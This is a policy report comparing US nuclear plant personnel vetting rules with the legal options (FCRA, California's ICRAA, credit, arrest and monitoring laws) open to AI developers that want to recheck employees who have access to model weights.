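A plant's protected area is the enclosed part of the site with controlled entry. Inside it are vital areas, which hold the equipment most important to safety. Anyone who enters either without an escort needs authorisation. The eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (the government's online text of section 73.56) also requires authorisation for anyone who could harm the plant's safety or security electronically, even from another city. The rule also covers armed guards and the officials who decide on everyone else's access.

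The company needs the applicant's written consent before it starts the checks. It confirms the applicant's identity, questions employers from the previous three years, and reads the full credit history and criminal record. It also speaks to references outside the applicant's close family and household. A psychologist or psychiatrist gives a standardised test with thresholds fixed in advance. Applicants with worrying scores and everyone applying for a critical job must also have a clinical interview.

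Critical jobs include reactor operators, armed officers and the managers who grant access. They also include the staff who administer or secure the plant's computer networks, whose work is most like running the servers that hold an AI model's weights.

### Behavioural observation

Behavioural observation is a formal programme in which staff learn to recognise behaviour in colleagues that could endanger the plant, and must report it. Everyone with access observes colleagues and is observed by them. They must pass an examination on the subject before they get access, then take refresher training or another examination about once a year.

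A worker can report a concern to a supervisor, to another designated manager or directly to the reviewing official, who decides on access. Anyone else who receives a report must promptly pass it to that official, who must then reassess the person reported. Workers can therefore bypass a reluctant supervisor, and yearly training reminds everyone of the duty to report, but neither guarantees that people will report their concerns.

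The rule defines reportable behaviour as anything that may adversely affect safety or security, including "questionable behavior patterns". This standard is vague, so some workers will report too little, and others might report a colleague for being moody, foreign or devout. Much depends on the judgement of the official who reviews the reports.

An official who has reason to doubt that someone is trustworthy must suspend or end that person's access during the investigation. Fear of such a response helped keep Teixeira's unit quiet. The nuclear rules reduce the damage to an innocent employee's career. Other plants can see a suspension while it lasts, but the company may not record it as a denial, and once a review clears the employee, it must erase the link between them and the suspension.

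### A reactor operator's first five years

Suppose a company hires a reactor operator and completes his checks in month 0. The table shows what happens under the rules in force in July 2026.

| When | What the company checks or requires |
|---|---|
| Before he gets access | Identity, past jobs, credit history, criminal record and references; psychological test and clinical interview; drug and alcohol test; examination in behavioural observation |
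| At least every 31 days | A manager confirms that he still needs to enter each vital area |
| Every year | His supervisor's review and his refresher training |
| By month 36 | New checks of his criminal record and credit history, within 30 days of each other |
| By month 60 | A new psychological assessment |
| At any time | Random drug and alcohol tests, colleagues' reports, and his own reports of arrests and charges |

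Most other staff have criminal and credit checks every five years instead of three, and they have no routine psychological reassessment. If a required check is late, the company must suspend the person's access until the check is done. This gives managers a strong reason to keep to the schedule, since a plant cannot run without its operators.

If police arrest the operator in month 14, he must promptly tell the company. The reviewing official must reconsider his access the day the report arrives. If the operator hides the arrest, the company might not learn of it until month 36, but hiding it is itself grounds for removing him.

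A debt that begins in month 14 could also go undiscovered until month 36, or until month 60 if he had an ordinary job at the plant. The duty to report covers arrests and court cases, not missed payments. His supervisor might notice he was under strain but would have to guess why.

Part 26 requires the number of random drug and alcohol tests each year to equal at least half the number of people in the programme. The operator can expect about 2.5 random tests in five years. If every selection is independent, his chance of having none is e<sup>−2.5</sup>, about 8 percent. He knows roughly when his next credit check is due but can't predict when a random test will come.

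### Denials and shared decisions

If one company denies somebody access, other plants must not let that person in, even with an escort, until the person has completed the full initial process again. If a company discovers something that counts against a current worker who also has access at other plants, it must tell the reviewing officials there the same day. Contractors often move between plants, so without these rules a person could lose access at one and start work at the next.

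A person who loses access can learn the reasons, supply more information and ask for a review by managers who are impartial and independent of the decision. Access remains withdrawn in the meantime. A defence contractor's employee who loses a security clearance can request a hearing before a judge, but Section 73.56 does not provide one. The reviewing managers work for the company that made the decision. A mistaken denial can shut someone out of the whole industry.

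### The rule changes of 2026

In March 2026 the NRC adopted Part 53, a new licensing framework for reactors. Most of section 73.56 stayed the same, but plants licensed under Part 53 can use a lighter programme if their design meets certain security criteria. Plants using it do not have to give psychological assessments or full training in behavioural observation.

The larger changes are still proposals. In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed loosening many of the rules for existing plants (*Modernizing Security Requirements*).

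| Requirement | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Credit checks after the first | Every three or five years | None |
| Supervisor's review | Every year | Every year, but only if the supervisor sees too little of the person to form a view |
| Repeat criminal checks | Every three or five years | Less often if the plant joins a service such as the FBI's Rap Back |
| Random testing of most plant employees | 50 percent a year | 25 percent a year |
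| Fitness-for-duty refresher training | Every year | Every two years |
| Audits of a plant's access programme | Every two years | Every three years |

The random testing rate would stay at 50 percent for reactor operators, security staff and certain supervisors. For other employees, the chance of going five years without a random test would rise from 8 to about 29 percent.

The commission also wants to let plants that use Rap Back renew their lists of who may enter vital areas less often. The argument for this is weak, because Rap Back can alert a company to an engineer's arrest but not to the fact that she has changed jobs and no longer needs to enter the control room.

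The commission justifies dropping repeat credit checks by saying they have added little value in practice. It considers criminal record updates and behavioural observation better at finding new problems. It gives no figures to support this, and it was acting on an executive order to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry. Still, few bodies have more experience of reassessing private staff, so its opinion deserves some weight.

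The US government's continuous vetting, by contrast, still relies on credit records. The difference may be justified, because the two systems guard against different crimes. Money is a common motive for spying, but a saboteur at a power plant would not usually have anything to sell. Stealing model weights is more like selling secrets than damaging a reactor, so an AI company should be cautious about adopting the commission's conclusion about debt.

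The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, opposes the proposal. Its *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) warns that plant owners could "dramatically weaken" their defences against terrorists. The group criticises the package as a whole, which also covers guards, barriers and armed exercises.

The executive order set a deadline of 18 months for final rules (Mondaq, *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*), so they are due by late November 2026. The first two major reactor rules that the NRC finalised under the order do not change how plants vet their staff. The first, in late October, covers test data from demonstration reactors (ExecutiveGov, *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*), and the second, in early November, covers licensing hearings (National Law Review,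 *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026).

### What the results can show

Plants send their drug and alcohol test results to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission every year, and the commission drew on about 35 years of them for its proposal. Contractors' staff test positive two to three times as often as the plants' own employees. Between 25 and 30 percent of each year's drug violations are detected attempts to cheat the test, usually with synthetic urine or other urine that isn't the donor's. The commission wants to let plants use saliva for every kind of test, because a collector can watch the donor provide it.

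These figures are weak evidence that testing deters drug use. The gap between contractors and employees also appears in tests taken before people get access, so it probably reflects who applies as well as how they behave afterwards. Low positive rates could mean that few people use drugs, that users stop because they fear a test, or that some cheat without being caught. The figures also measure drug and alcohol use, which is a poor guide to whether someone intends sabotage.

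Halving the random testing rate could help show whether the current rate deters substance use. If people behaved as before, plants would find about half as many positives in random tests, but the share of tests that came back positive would stay the same. A rising share would suggest that the old rate had been deterring some people. The proposed switch to saliva tests could also raise the share by catching people who now cheat, so the NRC would learn more if it made the two changes at different times.

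The commission inspects plants' access programmes, but its findings have a similar limit. A late credit check shows that a company broke the rules, but it doesn't show that the company missed a dangerous employee, and a plant with perfect paperwork could still employ one.

Too few insider cases are known to show whether reassessing staff works better than checking them once. In 1979, long before the present rules, two trainee operators at the Surry plant in Virginia poured caustic soda over new fuel. They said they wanted to expose poor security. Sharif Mobley, an American who worked as a labourer at several nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, passed the checks of the time. Yemen arrested him in 2010 as a suspected member of al-Qaeda, but officials did not report that he had harmed any plant.

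A long period without sabotage would not prove much either. If a weaker scheme allowed one serious attack every 50 years on average, there would still be a 73 percent chance of no attack in the 16 years since plants had to comply with the 2009 rules. Operating plants all follow essentially the same rules, so researchers cannot compare them with similar plants that don't reassess their staff.

### What an AI developer has today

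The nuclear scheme depends heavily on its legal mandate. Every plant must run the same basic checks, so a company cannot exempt a valued engineer or lose applicants to a competitor with looser checks. Employees who dislike the yearly review can see that it applies to everyone. No US law requires AI developers to reassess staff with weight access this way. A developer that does so voluntarily must follow the ordinary law on background reports and workplace monitoring, and its staff can move to a rival that doesn't reassess them.

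AI developers also have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's shared access decisions, so an engineer who loses access to model weights at one company could apply to another that knows nothing about it. Sharing these decisions would close the gap, but it would be risky without the nuclear industry's rules on consent, correction and review. Companies that compete for the same researchers could use a shared list to punish people who criticised their employer or left for a rival.

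A protected area is easier to create, because the nuclear rules already cover remote electronic access as well as physical entry. The isolated network that RAND recommends for work on model weights would serve the same purpose. Developers that let researchers copy weights to many servers would first have to bring those copies together to know whom to reassess.

Once a developer has such a boundary, it could adopt the 31-day list without a new law. Each month, a manager would confirm that everyone on the list still needed access. Under RAND's limit of 50 people working directly with the weights, this would take at most 50 short decisions. Researchers who had changed projects but kept their old permissions would lose them, and the company would not need to know about their private lives. The check would not stop a thief whose job required access.

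A developer could also set up a review procedure today. At a young company where the executives know everyone with weight access, an impartial manager may be hard to find, so the developer might need to bring in someone from outside.

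## US law on buying new background reports about current employees

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 is the main US law for an AI developer that chooses to recheck its staff, as nuclear plants must. It covers reports on criminal records, court judgments and reputation as well as credit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau enforce it, and employees can sue under it. The Act allows a developer to buy new reports on employees with weight access for years after they sign one authorization, provided the developer shows them any report before using it against them. California, where most leading US developers have their headquarters, adds stricter rules.

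### Which checks the Act covers

The Act applies throughout a person's employment. The U.S. Code (2011) defines employment purposes as evaluating someone for "employment, promotion, reassignment or retention as an employee", wording that was still in the Code in December 2025. A report that a company uses to decide whether an engineer should keep her access therefore falls under the same rules as the one it bought before hiring her.

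The rules apply when the information comes from a consumer reporting agency, a company that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. Credit bureaus and background-check companies qualify, and a private investigator can too. Even a one-line automated alert from such a company is probably a consumer report, because the Act sets no minimum length or format.

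An employer can avoid most of the Act by searching public records itself. In a June 1998 letter, reproduced in FindLaw's *FTC Staff Opinion Letter* (2008), FTC staff explained that courts and state police are not normally reporting agencies, so records an employer gets directly from them are not consumer reports. They still advised employers to tell people which records had counted against them, because public records can be wrong or incomplete. A developer with 50 people working directly on its weights could search local court records twice a year, but it would have to know which courts to search, and it could not get a credit file this way. The Act also does not cover a company's own logs of what its staff do, which fall under other laws.

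### From the first form to the final notice

Suppose a developer buys monthly alerts on the engineer from the earlier example, who falls behind on a loan in month 14. The first three steps below come from the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, and the fourth comes from a later section of the same Act.

| Step | When | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Before it buys a report | Tell her in writing, in a document that contains nothing else, that it may obtain one |
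| Authorisation | Before it buys a report | Get her written permission, which may be on the same page |
| Copy | Before any adverse action | Give her the report and a written summary of her rights |
| Final notice | After the adverse action | Tell her what it has done, name the reporting company, and explain that she can get a free copy and dispute errors |

Courts take the words "nothing else" almost literally. In *Syed v. M-I* (2017), the federal appeals court that covers California found that an employer had wilfully broken the law by adding a waiver of liability to the disclosure. FTC staff had warned against such waivers in the June 1998 letter. In *Gilberg v. California Check Cashing Stores* (2019), the same court ruled that an employer also may not add disclosures required by state law. The FTC accepts a brief description of what a consumer report is, if it does not distract from the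 notice.

A wilful violation can cost an employer $100 to $1,000 per person, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The potential total is much larger for a retailer with 100,000 applicants than for a developer with 50 enrolled staff.

The term "adverse action" covers any decision for employment purposes that adversely affects a current employee. FTC staff have applied it to someone who loses a security clearance, and with it an assignment, because of a report, even if their salary would have stayed the same. A developer that takes the engineer off work with model weights because of her credit report has very probably taken an adverse action, even if it gives her equally well-paid work elsewhere.

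The developer must give her a copy of the report before it withdraws her access, but how long it must then wait is unclear. In a February 1998 letter, reproduced on another FindLaw page titled *FTC Staff Opinion Letter* (2008), FTC staff wrote that the law sets no waiting period and that the purpose of the requirement was to let people discuss the report with their employer before it acts. They have since added that some reasonable time must pass. Many employers wait five business days. The appeals court took a narrower view of the requirement in *Walker v. Fred Meyer* (2020), ruling that the Act gives people a chance to dispute errors with the reporting company but no right to discuss the report with the employer.

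A five-day wait does little harm for most jobs, but it warns someone who can copy model weights while leaving their access in place. The nuclear rules instead require suspension during the investigation. A developer could suspend the engineer's access on full pay during the wait, but a court might treat the suspension itself as an adverse action. If the developer already required a second person to approve every copy of the weights, the engineer could keep her access during the wait at much lower risk.

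The Act has an exception for national security investigations, but only federal agencies can use it, and private developers have no equivalent power. The head of the agency must find in writing that showing the person the report would, for example, endanger someone's life, lead to the destruction of evidence or compromise classified information. The agency must still give the person a copy when the investigation ends, with any classified parts removed.

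### Whether one signature can cover later reports

The wording of the federal Act suggests that the engineer does not have to sign a new form for each monthly alert. The employer must make its disclosure "at any time before the report is procured", which sets no limit on how long before. However, the Act refers to authorising "the report" in the singular, which could mean that each report needs its own signature.

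FTC staff take the more permissive reading, that an employer can ask for a single blanket authorisation when someone applies or later, and that it remains valid for as long as the person works there. The disclosure must state clearly that it covers reports during employment as well as the hiring check. A developer whose old forms mention only the job application would therefore need new signatures from its existing staff.

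A federal court in Pennsylvania reached the same result in *Kelchner v. Sycamore Manor Health Center* (2004). The employer had asked existing staff to authorise reports at any time during their employment, and dismissed one employee who refused to sign. The court ruled that the Act allowed the blanket authorisation and did not protect her from dismissal. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2005, but its opinion does not bind other courts.

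This is reasonably strong support for standing consent under federal law, though weaker than employers' wide use of such consent might suggest. FTC staff opinions do not bind judges, and the Act does not address what happens if an employee later withdraws her consent. A cautious developer would stop buying reports on her and treat the withdrawal as a refusal.

*Kelchner* also shows that an employee may have little choice. She can refuse, but her employer can make her access or her job conditional on signing, much as the government does with its clearance forms. Her practical protection comes later, when she sees the report and can correct it.

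### Investigations of suspected misconduct

Before 1996, employers could obtain reports on suspected misconduct without notifying the employee or asking permission, according to FTC testimony to Congress in 2000. Congress removed that exemption in 1996. The FTC (2000) confirmed that an outside investigator or law firm that regularly investigated staff misconduct would generally count as a reporting agency. Employers who suspected theft or harassment would therefore have had to ask the suspect for signed permission before bringing in outside help, which they were reluctant to do.

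In 2003, Congress changed the law again to let employers commission outside investigations of suspected work-related misconduct, or of compliance with the law or the employer's own written policies, without telling the employee or getting their consent. An employer that takes adverse action as a result must then give the employee a summary of the nature and substance of the findings. The summary does not have to name the people who supplied the information.

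The exception would have fitted Linwei Ding's case well. Google had written rules that he had allegedly broken, and once it had seen someone else scanning his badge, it also had evidence of misconduct. It could then have hired an investigator to search Chinese company registers without telling him.

The exception has four main limits:

- It does not cover inquiries into a person's credit, so an employer still needs authorisation to find out whether a suspected thief is in debt.
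- The employer may share the findings only with its own agents, government officials, certain industry regulators and others entitled to them by law. It could not warn a rival developer about the suspect under this exception.
- A policy must be in writing and must predate the investigation, as the law firm Littler notes in Littler's *FACT and How It Affects FCRA and Employment Investigations Vail Letter*.
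- FTC staff apply it only to current employees. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Closes Investigation Against Health Care Provider* (2015) describes their letter to a company that had faced questions about its checks on applicants, in which they called the exception "a narrow technical correction".

The exemption's provision on written policies would be much easier to rely on if the policy were specific, such as a duty to declare outside directorships, and the investigation kept to that question. A developer could instead require everyone with weight access to remain trustworthy, then treat every repeat check as an investigation of compliance. Littler's reading lends this some support, since it considers the exemption very broad and thinks it may extend to audits of information technology and losses. However, the consent rules would then apply to almost no repeat checks on current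 staff, and the FTC rejected a similar argument about applicants because the exception would "swallow the rule".

### California's consent rules

The California law that causes developers the most difficulty is the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA). Under federal law, an investigative report is based on interviews with people who know the employee. ICRAA defines the term more widely, to include information from any source about someone's character, reputation or way of life, so it covers an ordinary criminal-record check. A separate California act covers reports limited to credit.

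ICRAA requires its own disclosure, which must name the reporting company and describe the nature and scope of the investigation. The employee must authorise the report in writing. She can tick a box to ask for a copy, which the employer must send within three business days of receiving the report, even if it contains nothing bad. Because of the *Gilberg* decision, the developer cannot combine this disclosure with the federal one, so the engineer would sign two sets of forms before her first criminal-record check.

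Many employment lawyers advise California employers to repeat these steps for every new report. ICRAA applies when an employer seeks a report "at any time" during employment, and the employer must describe the investigation it has requested, which is hard to do years in advance. An employer could argue that a continuous service is a single investigation whose nature and scope can be described in one form. No California appeals court appears to have settled the question.

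If each monthly alert needs a new form, a developer with 50 enrolled staff must collect 600 signatures a year, and a daily service would be impossible. Screening every six months, as RAND suggests, would need only 100. In the earlier example, that schedule provided most of the gain in speed over a five-year cycle, so a developer that follows the cautious legal advice would not lose much.

The California Supreme Court has confirmed that existing staff can sue. In *Connor v. First Student* (2018), school bus drivers objected to background checks their employer ran after taking over another bus company. The employer argued that ICRAA overlapped so much with the state's credit-reporting act that nobody could tell which applied. The court disagreed and ruled that employers can obey both. A person who sues individually can recover $10,000 or actual losses, whichever is greater.

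California has its own exception for an employer who suspects an employee of wrongdoing. The employer then needs neither the employee's consent nor to send her a copy of the report. California is stricter than federal law about records that an employer collects itself. The employer must normally give the employee a copy within seven days, unless she has waived that right or the employer is investigating suspected misconduct. An employer that searches court records itself instead of using a reporting company therefore avoids fewer duties in San Francisco than it would elsewhere.

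### Credit reports and the trade-secret exception

Since 2012, section 1024.5 of California's Labor Code has prohibited employers from using credit reports for employment purposes unless the job falls under a listed exception. The important exception for AI developers covers jobs with access to confidential or proprietary information, including trade secrets. The information must have economic value because others do not know it, and the employer must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

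The engineer in the example would almost certainly qualify. The weights of an unreleased or closed model are valuable largely because rivals lack them. If the developer keeps them on an isolated network and limits who can copy them, it is making a reasonable effort at secrecy. The exception depends on the job, so it would not justify buying credit reports on every employee. The employer would need a different exception for a salesperson who only uses the model through a chat window. The employer must also tell the engineer in writing which exception it relies on.

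The legal case for checking is harder to make for a researcher who works only on a model whose weights the company has published. She has no access to secret weights, though she may know unpublished training methods. The case is also harder for a company that lets every researcher copy closed weights to any server, because it might struggle to show that it makes reasonable efforts at secrecy. Tighter access would reduce the risk of theft and strengthen the legal case for checking the employees who still have it.

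New York City has also restricted employers' use of credit history since 2015, and a similar statewide law took effect on 18 April 2026. The table compares the state laws.

| | California | New York State |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Using a credit report | Requesting or using credit history, including asking the employee about missed payments |
| Exception most relevant to model weights | Access to confidential information or trade secrets | Regular access to trade secrets in a job that is not clerical |
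| Other relevant exception | Certain managers | People who can modify systems that protect the company's networks or databases |

New York's wording would cover researchers who work with weights every day. An engineer who can reach them only in an emergency might not have "regular" access, though she could qualify if she controls the security systems. The broader restriction also affects self-reporting, so a developer can't replace credit reports with a rule that all its New York staff must declare their debts.

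### Arrests and convictions of current staff

California also limits what an employer can do with an alert about a crime. If police arrest the engineer for drunk driving, her employer can ask her about it while the case is pending. But section 432.7 of the Labor Code generally prohibits the employer from using an arrest that did not lead to a conviction in deciding whether to promote or dismiss her. A private employer in California would therefore have to be much more careful than a federal vetting official, who can consider the conduct behind an arrest even if prosecutors drop the case.

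The state's Fair Chance Act mainly covers hiring. An employer with five or more staff may not ask about convictions until it has made a conditional offer, and it must then consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and how it relates to the job. If the employer still plans to withdraw the offer, it must give the person notice, a copy of any report and at least five business days to respond.

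Regulations that took effect in October 2023 extend these duties to some current employees. They cover staff who apply for another job with the same employer, and staff whose criminal history the employer reviews because of a change in ownership, management, policy or practice. A developer that introduces repeat checks for existing staff has changed its policy, so the first round would very likely fall under the Act. It is less clear whether later rounds would, because the policy would no longer be new.

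Developers in San Francisco must also follow the city's ordinance. It covers current employees even without a change of policy, generally excludes convictions more than seven years old, and gives people seven days to respond before an employer dismisses them or refuses them a promotion. None of these rules prevents an employer from acting on a recent conviction for stealing trade secrets. They mostly slow the decision and require the employer to explain how an offence relates to weight access.

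### Uber's continuous checks of drivers

Uber is probably the best known commercial user of continuous criminal-record checks. In 2018 it began receiving notices of new criminal charges against its US drivers, in addition to the checks it ran before they joined and every year afterward. The company verifies each notice and decides whether the driver can stay on the app.

Uber said in its first US safety report, published in December 2019, that continuous screening had led it to remove more than 40,000 drivers. This is good evidence that alerts can work at scale in a private company. The figure is hard to turn into a success rate, though, because it does not show how many drivers would have lost access at the next yearly check anyway, how serious the charges were, or how many removals were mistakes.

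Uber's screening problem is also easier than an AI developer's. Uber wants to find people charged with assault or drunk driving, and police usually learn about those offences. Someone who plans to copy model weights may have no criminal record before the theft, as the cases at Google and Twitter suggest.

In 2017 Uber agreed to pay $7.5 million to settle drivers' claims that it had obtained background reports on them without a proper disclosure and had removed drivers without first sending them copies. These claims predated continuous screening, and a settlement does not prove them. Other drivers have sued Checkr, which runs many of Uber's checks, alleging that it attributed other people's crimes to them. A driver wrongly matched to a criminal can lose income the same day, so a correction several weeks later does not fully undo the harm.

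Uber treats its drivers as independent contractors. FTC staff think the Fair Credit Reporting Act's disclosure and consent rules can protect people who are not technically employees, but some federal courts have disagreed. Because the question is unsettled, the simplest course for an AI developer that gives outside contractors access to weights is to give them the same disclosure and consent forms as employees.

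### Worker dossiers and data brokers

The newest services go beyond criminal and credit records. A vendor can combine a person's social media posts, work history and other data into a profile, or into a score for how likely she is to leave or cause harm. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance warning that a company that assembles such data for employers can be a consumer reporting agency. If it is, the Bureau said, the employer must get the worker's consent, share the report with her before taking adverse action and respect her right to dispute it.

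The bureau withdrew this guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. It also dropped a proposed rule on data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. Biometric Update's *There's a national reckoning in the US on data brokers* explains that the rule would have classified them as reporting agencies, partly to reduce the risk of espionage. A foreign intelligence service can buy the same information about an engineer's debts and movements that her employer wants for its own checks, so a rule that regulated her employer's checks might also have protected her.

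The withdrawals reduce the risk that the bureau will bring a case, but they did not change the Act. An employee can still argue in court that a vendor's score is a consumer report, and the Act's definition supports her if the vendor combined outside data to help employers judge staff. Her case would be weaker if the software analysed only her employer's records on the employer's computers. A developer that buys insider-risk scores without employees' consent would be relying on the bureau's current lack of interest in enforcement, which could change well before an employee's time to sue runs out.

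### Whether Congress should override the state rules

Tom Lyons thinks disclosure duties can defeat the purpose of a security check. He is a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies counter economic espionage. In *Stealth Stealing*, his written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026, he asked Congress to give companies, particularly in technology, federal authority to check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence (Lyons, 2026). He also asked Congress to override ICRAA. He said its disclosure duties in effect prevent these checks, because an employer should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it concerns.

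A guilty engineer who reads in an assessment that her company has noticed her contact with a particular investor in Beijing learns which contact to hide, and she might work out who reported it. An innocent engineer may be understandably upset to learn that an investigator has been studying her friends.

ICRAA still allows a company to check an employee's foreign ties, so "prevents" is too strong. The company must disclose the check, get the employee's permission and provide a copy if the employee asks, but these duties do not apply when it suspects the employee of wrongdoing. The dispute is therefore mainly about routine checks on people who have given no cause for suspicion.

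Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes a narrower change, in which Congress would override the procedural requirements of ICRAA and similar state laws only for defined sensitive AI roles and leave the other protections in place. It recommends matching the depth of checks to an employee's access, with the strictest checks for the few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. It also suggests that the government could hold sensitive findings and give developers only a recommendation. Its evidence that ICRAA obstructs foreign-influence checks is Lyons's testimony, and neither source describes a case in which a disclosure warned a spy or made a company abandon a check.

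Overriding ICRAA would also leave the federal Act in force. A developer could then run a routine assessment without sending a copy to everyone who asked. But if the assessment led the developer to withdraw an engineer's access, the federal Act would normally still require it to give her the report first. These cases worry Lyons most because the investigator found something. To solve his problem completely, Congress would have to amend the federal Act too.

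Part of the problem has a simpler solution, because FTC staff accept that a reporting company can write a report that does not identify its sources, and the employer can pass it on in that form. The employer cannot receive a full report and black out the names itself. The engineer would still learn what the company believes about her, but might not learn who told it.

The case for the disclosure duties is that background information is often wrong or misleading, and an employee can dispute a report only if she knows it exists and what is in it. In a 2012 FTC study of 1,001 people, about one in five found a credit report error that a credit bureau then corrected. Most of the errors were too small to affect a loan, but GAO also found serious problems in the government's own vetting data. FTC's *When is an employment background screening company a “consumer reporting agency”?* reminds screening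 companies that they must reinvestigate information a person disputes, and must follow "strict procedures" to keep public records used for employment complete and up to date.

Checks for foreign influence are especially prone to mistaken identity. Many people in China have names that are spelled the same in Latin letters, so a search of company registers could easily link an engineer to a stranger's business. She could correct this in minutes by giving her date of birth or her name in Chinese characters. If the developer quietly moved her to other work instead, she might never learn why, and the developer would lose a good engineer without improving its security.

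The federal national security exception could be a model for a compromise. Congress could let developers delay disclosure for defined jobs when they have specific written reasons to think disclosure would ruin an investigation, then require them to share the findings once the investigation ends. An independent official would have to approve the delay, since a company has an interest in keeping its mistakes secret. This would protect the investigation and still give an innocent engineer a late chance to correct her file.

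## What employers may monitor or ask after hiring in the US, the UK and the EU

A US employer may generally monitor its own systems unless a particular law forbids it, whereas an employer in the UK or the European Union (EU) needs a legal justification before it collects anything about an identifiable employee. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act does not cover what a company learns from its own logs, from its managers or by asking its staff, but other laws do.

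### Logs and messages on company systems in the US

The main US federal law on monitoring is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. Its first part extended the older wiretapping law to electronic messages. It prohibits intercepting a message in transit, but one party's consent makes the interception lawful. Employers usually get that consent through a monitoring policy that staff acknowledge when they join.

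The Act's second part prohibits unauthorised access to stored messages, except by the provider of the messaging service. In *Fraser v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance* (2003), a federal appeals court ruled that this exception allowed an insurer to search an agent's email on the insurer's own system.

The Act barely restricts logs of who copied a file, because they do not contain anyone's messages. Logging every command that reads or moves model weights is probably the easiest kind of monitoring to defend in the US. Google already had logs of Linwei Ding's uploads, and federal law would not have stopped it from examining them sooner.

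Some states require employers to notify staff of monitoring. Since May 2022, New York employers that monitor email, calls or internet use have had to tell new staff in writing, get their acknowledgement and post the notice where staff can see it. Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws, but Connecticut lets an employer skip the notice if it has reasonable grounds to believe that staff are breaking the law and that monitoring may produce evidence.

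California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. Its constitutional right to privacy also applies to private companies. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), an employer had hidden a camera in two employees' office to find out who was viewing pornography there at night. The state's Supreme Court found that the camera intruded on their privacy but rejected their claim, because the employer had a good reason and had kept the surveillance narrow. A developer investigating a suspected theft would be in a similar position if it limited the search to the relevant people and dates.

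### Private accounts, travel and outside work

California employers may not ask staff for the passwords to their personal social media accounts, or make them log in while a manager watches. The law makes an exception for posts that an employer reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. New York has had a similar law since March 2024, and neither law stops employers from reading public posts.

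Entering a private online group by pretending to be someone else can break federal law. In *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002), an airline executive used two pilots' names, with their permission, to read another pilot's password-protected website, which criticised the company. A federal appeals court let the pilot who ran the site sue under the Stored Communications Act. A company that used a borrowed login to enter a chat group like Jack Teixeira's would risk a similar lawsuit.

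Travel and outside jobs are much easier to ask about. No general US law prevents a developer from requiring staff with weight access to declare directorships, shares in competitors or plans to work from abroad. California bans most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor after they leave, but an employer can usually forbid current staff to work for one. New York protects lawful recreation outside working hours, with an exception for a material conflict of interest involving trade secrets. The New York law would probably protect a holiday in China, but it would clearly not protect a secret post as chief executive of a Chinese AI company.

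Tracking employees' movements is harder to justify than logging where a company laptop connects to the network. California, for example, makes it a crime to attach a tracking device to someone's car without the owner's consent.

### Foreign contacts and money

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by national origin, and federal immigration law prohibits most discrimination by citizenship in hiring and firing. A developer can still ask everyone with weight access whether a foreign government or company has approached them, paid them or offered them a job. Asking only staff born in China or Saudi Arabia would give those employees good evidence for a discrimination lawsuit.

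A rule that applies to everyone can also be unlawful if it mainly disadvantages one group. Barring people with close relatives abroad would exclude far more immigrants than others, so the employer would have to show that the rule was necessary for the job. A 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give discrimination claims of this kind low priority, but employees can still bring them. Title VII's national security exception covers only jobs for which a federal statute or executive order imposes security requirements, so a developer's own rules would not qualify.

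State laws differ on what employers may find out about an employee's debts. New York restricts questions about missed payments as well as credit reports, while California restricts only credit reports. Federal law bars employers from dismissing someone solely for going bankrupt, or because a creditor has taken part of their wages to repay a single debt.

The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring lie-detector tests, so a private developer could not copy the CIA's routine polygraphs, which Aldrich Ames passed and Harold Nicholson failed. Employers may request a test while investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, if the employee had access to the missing property and they reasonably suspect that person. Even then, they need other evidence before acting on the result.

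### Health questions

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, employers may require current staff to take medical examinations or answer questions about disability only if this is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer usually needs objective evidence that a medical condition is affecting the person's work or makes them dangerous to others.

Routine psychological assessments like those at nuclear plants would therefore be very risky legally for an AI developer. Federal regulations require the plants to conduct them, but no such regulation covers AI companies. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled that a common psychological test was a medical examination, even though the employer said it was only measuring personality traits in candidates for promotion. A developer might argue that the theft of weights is dangerous enough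 to make testing necessary, but it would also have to show that the test identifies likely thieves. The PERSEREC studies of spies provide little evidence for this because they have no comparison group.

Managers can still respond to what they see. If the engineer from the earlier examples looks exhausted and starts skipping security steps, her manager may ask how she is and insist that she follow the procedures. Asking whether she takes antidepressants would usually be unlawful.

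### Politics, unions and whistleblowing

The US Constitution's protection of free speech restricts the government, so private employees depend mostly on state law for protection. California forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities or threatening to fire employees for those activities. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the state's Supreme Court ruled that this protection covers campaigning for a cause as well as for a candidate.

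This matters for AI developers because RAND describes recruiters who appeal to an employee's fear that AI is advancing too fast. An engineer in San Francisco may share that fear and join a weekend protest about it. Her employer can dismiss her for giving the protesters a copy of the weights, but it would have a weak legal case for withdrawing her access because she attended.

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It excludes supervisors and managers. An employer may not spy on such activity or give staff the impression that it is. An insider-risk program that flags sudden bursts of private messages among colleagues could easily flag employees organising a petition, so the company needs to decide beforehand how its reviewers will respond.

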